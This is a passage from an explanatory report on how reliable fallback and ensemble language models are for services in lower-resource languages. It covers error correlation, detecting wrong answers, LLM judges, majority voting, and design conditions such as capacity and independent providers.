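Spoken questions also require speech recognition. *VākQA* (2026) tested this in Telugu. Answers scored 3.63 on the study's scale when the model was given a correct Telugu transcript, but between 2.44 and 2.80 when software had to recognise and translate the speech. In one case, the speech software mistranscribed the word for ringworm, and the model's answer changed from "fungus" to "heat".

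### A worked example

In this invented example, a service has a main model and a fallback from another company. In English, the main model gets 5% of questions wrong and the fallback gets 7% wrong. In a small language, the main model gets 15% wrong and the fallback 40%. The correlation between their errors is 0.3 in both languages.

The joint-failure formula from the discussion of shared failures gives the share of questions that both models get wrong:

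English: 0.05 × 0.07 + 0.3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.07 × 0.93) = 0.020

Small language: 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.3 × √(0.15 × 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.60) = 0.112

When the main model is wrong, the fallback is also wrong about 40% of the time in English and 75% of the time in the small language, whether it gives the same wrong answer or a different one. These shares are the rate at which both models are wrong divided by the main model's error rate.

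| Out of 1,000 questions | English | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Main model wrong | 50 | 150 |
| Both models wrong | 20 | 112 |
| Only the main model wrong | 30 | 38 |
| Only the fallback wrong | 50 | 288 |
| Wrong answers if the fallback handles everything | 70 | 400 |

The correlation between the two models' errors is the same in both languages, so the difference comes from the error rates, mainly the fallback's. Even if their errors were independent, the fallback would fail on 40% of the main model's mistakes in the small language, compared with 7% in English.

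Both services continue during an outage, but the English service gets 7% of its answers wrong, which most callers would hardly notice, while the small-language service gets 40% wrong.

Whether a fallback that is wrong 40% of the time is better than no service depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer does one unit of good. In English, the fallback is worth using unless a wrong answer does more than about 13 units of harm (0.93 ÷ 0.07). In the small language, the limit is 1.5 units (0.60 ÷ 0.40). A fallback this weak might be acceptable for suggesting when to plant maize, but not for drug doses.

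The operator could also use the fallback every day to check the main model and have staff review each disagreement. Leaving aside questions that both models get wrong, staff would review 80 disagreements per 1,000 questions in English to find 30 of the main model's errors, and 326 per 1,000 in the small language to find 38.

### Why faults are harder to notice

A fluent wrong answer doesn't trigger an error message the way an outage does, so an operator needs another way to recognise it before switching to a fallback model. The usual automatic methods for detecting wrong answers are less reliable in many lower-resource languages.

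The simplest method uses the model's own confidence. Grimbly tested seven open-weight models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages, measuring confidence as the probability each model gave its chosen answer. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 82% of the time in English and 60% in the African languages, compared with 50% by chance.

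If such a model answered only the questions it was most confident about, passed the rest to staff, and had to keep its error rate as low as in English, it could answer just 7.6% of the African-language questions. A helpline with 1,000 of these questions a day would have to pass about 924 to staff. If the model's confidence scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer 50.8%. About half of the shortfall therefore arises because the model gets fewer answers right, and half because its confidence scores don't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Adjusting the scores to match the real error rates doesn't help, because the answers stay in the same order.

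The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so frontier models may do better. The tested models' confidence was also poor on the hardest English questions, which suggests that part of the gap comes from difficulty rather than language, but a helpline would have the same problem in either case.

Programs trained to detect hallucinations, or invented answers, hold up better. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on four open-weight models. The best ones read the model's internal activity while it answers. On questions about capitals, the models were on average 64% less accurate in Bengali than in English, but one such detector's score fell by only 6%. On exam questions, which are closer to Grimbly's test, its score fell by 18% to 22%.

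These results depend on training the detector in the language it will check. When Datta and colleagues trained detectors only on English, average scores fell by 19% to 38% in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Training a detector in the target language took about 2,000 marked answers for each type of question, which may be hard to collect in Fongbe or Wolof. The best detectors also need access to a model's internal activity, which operators usually can't get through an API, so they suit self-hosted models.

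Even a detector that works equally well in every language will miss more errors where there are more to find. If it caught 80% of wrong answers in the worked example, it would miss 10 wrong answers per 1,000 questions in English and 30 in the small language, or 80 while the fallback was running.

Another option is to have one model judge another's answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that did this in several languages or in lower-resource ones. Fifteen relied on judges from a single model family, and eight reported no check of the judge's reliability. In earlier studies that the review cites, judges agreed less with people in Bengali and Odia, and GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, especially in lower-resource languages. Inflated scores are a particular problem for failover, because they would let through the answers that should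 trigger a switch.

AI judges can overlook faults that native speakers notice. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares their scores for text in Bashkir, a language of Russia. The AI judges' scores tracked those of native speakers moderately well on grammar (correlation 0.46), but on whether the text was proper Bashkir, the correlation was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. On that question, the AI judges ranked GPT-2, a model from 2019, above a much newer model from the Russian company Yandex, while native speakers ranked the Yandex model higher.

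Shah found that judges' scores also fell less than accuracy. Averaged over two models, accuracy was 62% lower in Romanian than in English, but the judges' scores were only 29% lower. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the judges' scores also covered political and cultural bias, which changed little. Still, an operator who watched only the judges' scores would have underestimated how many verdicts were wrong.

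### When more models make a service less accurate

A service could use several models all the time instead of keeping one in reserve. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending each question to the most suitable of many models, with independent judges assessing what each model does well. Several of the researchers work for Martian, which builds such routing systems. They argue partly from Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if independent voters are each right more often than wrong, their majority decision becomes more reliable as the group grows.

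The theorem's basic version assumes that the voters are equally good. When they aren't, a majority vote can be less accurate than the strongest model alone. Suppose the worked example uses yes-or-no questions and adds a third model with the same error rate as the fallback. If all three err independently, a majority vote is right 98.9% of the time in English, compared with 95% for the main model alone. In the small language, the vote is right only 76.8% of the time, compared with 85% for the main model, because the two weaker models outvote it too often.

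An August 2026 experiment on Gujarati had a similar result. In *HomoEnsNER*, Bhogayata (2026) trained small models to find names of people, places and organisations in Gujarati sentences. The baseline was GujaratiBERT, a model trained only on Gujarati text. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Five copies of GujaratiBERT, trained separately | 0.844 |
| GujaratiBERT alone | 0.835 |
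| GujaratiBERT and two MuRIL models for Indian languages | 0.832 |
| GujaratiBERT, IndicBERT and mBERT | 0.797 |
| GujaratiBERT and IndicBERT | 0.797 |

Every combination of GujaratiBERT with a different kind of model scored lower than GujaratiBERT alone. Only the combination of five GujaratiBERT copies scored higher, but it would not protect against a gap in GujaratiBERT's training text.

The task was narrow, and Bhogayata ran each system once on one dataset, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The last row is also odd, because that system weighted each model's vote by its earlier test score. In a vote between two models the heavier vote always wins, so the pair should have matched whichever model had the higher earlier score. Some of the loss may come from how the study combined the models. The experiment gives operators a reason to test a combination before trusting it, but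 it doesn't show that using different chatbots would make a Gujarati helpline worse.

### The cases for and against

The best argument for a fallback is that it costs little and works quickly. Most providers charge by the token, so a reserve model costs almost nothing until the service needs it. For short outages, even a weak one can be worthwhile. Suppose the small-language service in the worked example receives 1,000 questions a day and loses its main model for 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours. Of the roughly 365 questions that arrive during the outage, the fallback answers 219 correctly and 146 wrongly. The main model would have got 55 wrong. The extra 91 mistakes are few compared with the roughly 55,000 the main model makes in an ordinary year.

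Over a longer withdrawal of 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, the fallback would give 7,200 wrong answers, compared with 2,700 from the main model. By then, callers might have stopped trusting the service.

*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), an article by an Amazon engineer, explains why the company almost never uses fallback strategies. AWS, which published it, warns that they can cause more problems than they fix and that a bad one may take years to do its damage. If a fallback model answers callers for only nine hours a year, its operators have few chances to notice that its prompt is out of date or that a new version has become worse in Hausa.

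A fallback also leaves the market as concentrated as before. In the example, the reserve provider handles 0.1% of the questions and earns about that share of the revenue, so it has little reason to improve its model in the language. A model that runs only during outages also doesn't correct the main model's everyday mistakes. A fallback is a compensating control, meaning that it reduces the harm from dependence without removing the cause.

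Sending a tenth of the questions to the second model every day would keep it tested and give its provider some income. This would add two wrong answers per 1,000 questions in English and 25 in the small language, so accuracy would fall most in the service that most needs another supplier. Where only one model is adequate, the operator can't diversify properly, and a fallback with human help may be the best choice until a second good model exists.

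### When a fallback is enough

During an outage, the share of callers who get a correct answer is

a × c × r,

where a is the chance that the fallback is still available, c is the share of callers it has the capacity to serve, and r is the share of its answers that are right. With invented values of 95%, 80% and 60%, only 46% of callers would get a correct answer. Because the three numbers multiply, a very low value for any of them makes the fallback nearly useless, however good the other two are.

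The fallback keeps r high only if it meets the service's quality threshold in the users' language. English scores are a poor guide to this, and the second-best model may be far behind the best. In *AfrIFact* (2026), a test of fact-checking in African languages, GPT-5.2 did substantially better than the other models in every setting. Native speakers should test the fallback with the prompt and translation tools it will use in an emergency.

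A high value of a requires a separate provider and separate cloud and translation services. AWS applies the same principle to its data centres, which it divides into groups with independent systems that share little or nothing, and its engineers avoid changing several groups at the same time. If the threat is a government order, the two providers also need to be under different governments, or the operator needs its own copy of the fallback. A separate base model also matters for r, because a fallback built on the same base as the main model may repeat its mistakes.

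A fallback model that works for one caller may lack the capacity for everyone to switch at once. Pandey and Singh tested this by accident when they moved 100 simultaneous conversations to a free version of Google's Gemini that accepted 15 requests a minute. Answering each conversation once would take almost seven minutes at that rate. Each rejected request was retried after exactly two seconds, so the requests kept arriving together, Gemini kept rejecting them and the gateway eventually crashed.

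The standard remedy is to double the wait after each refusal, up to a limit, and add a random delay so that requests spread out. *FailureAtlas* (2026) also recommends a circuit breaker, which temporarily stops requests to a struggling provider. These measures prevent a crash but don't add capacity. If most of a country's Hausa services use the same company as their fallback, each may need a contract guaranteeing a certain number of requests per minute. An operator with its own machines has to buy enough for its busiest hour.

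A fallback that meets all these conditions can replace diversification for keeping a service running, because the operator then has a second adequate supplier, even if it chooses to use it rarely. The fallback still needs regular drills, because a provider can change its model, prices or limits at any time. In a drill, the operator switches to the fallback for an hour, sends it real questions at the rate of a busy day, and switches back. If the fallback is weak in the language, testing it on stored questions is safer than testing it on live callers. Native speakers then have to mark the answers, because the software can check only that the fallback replied.
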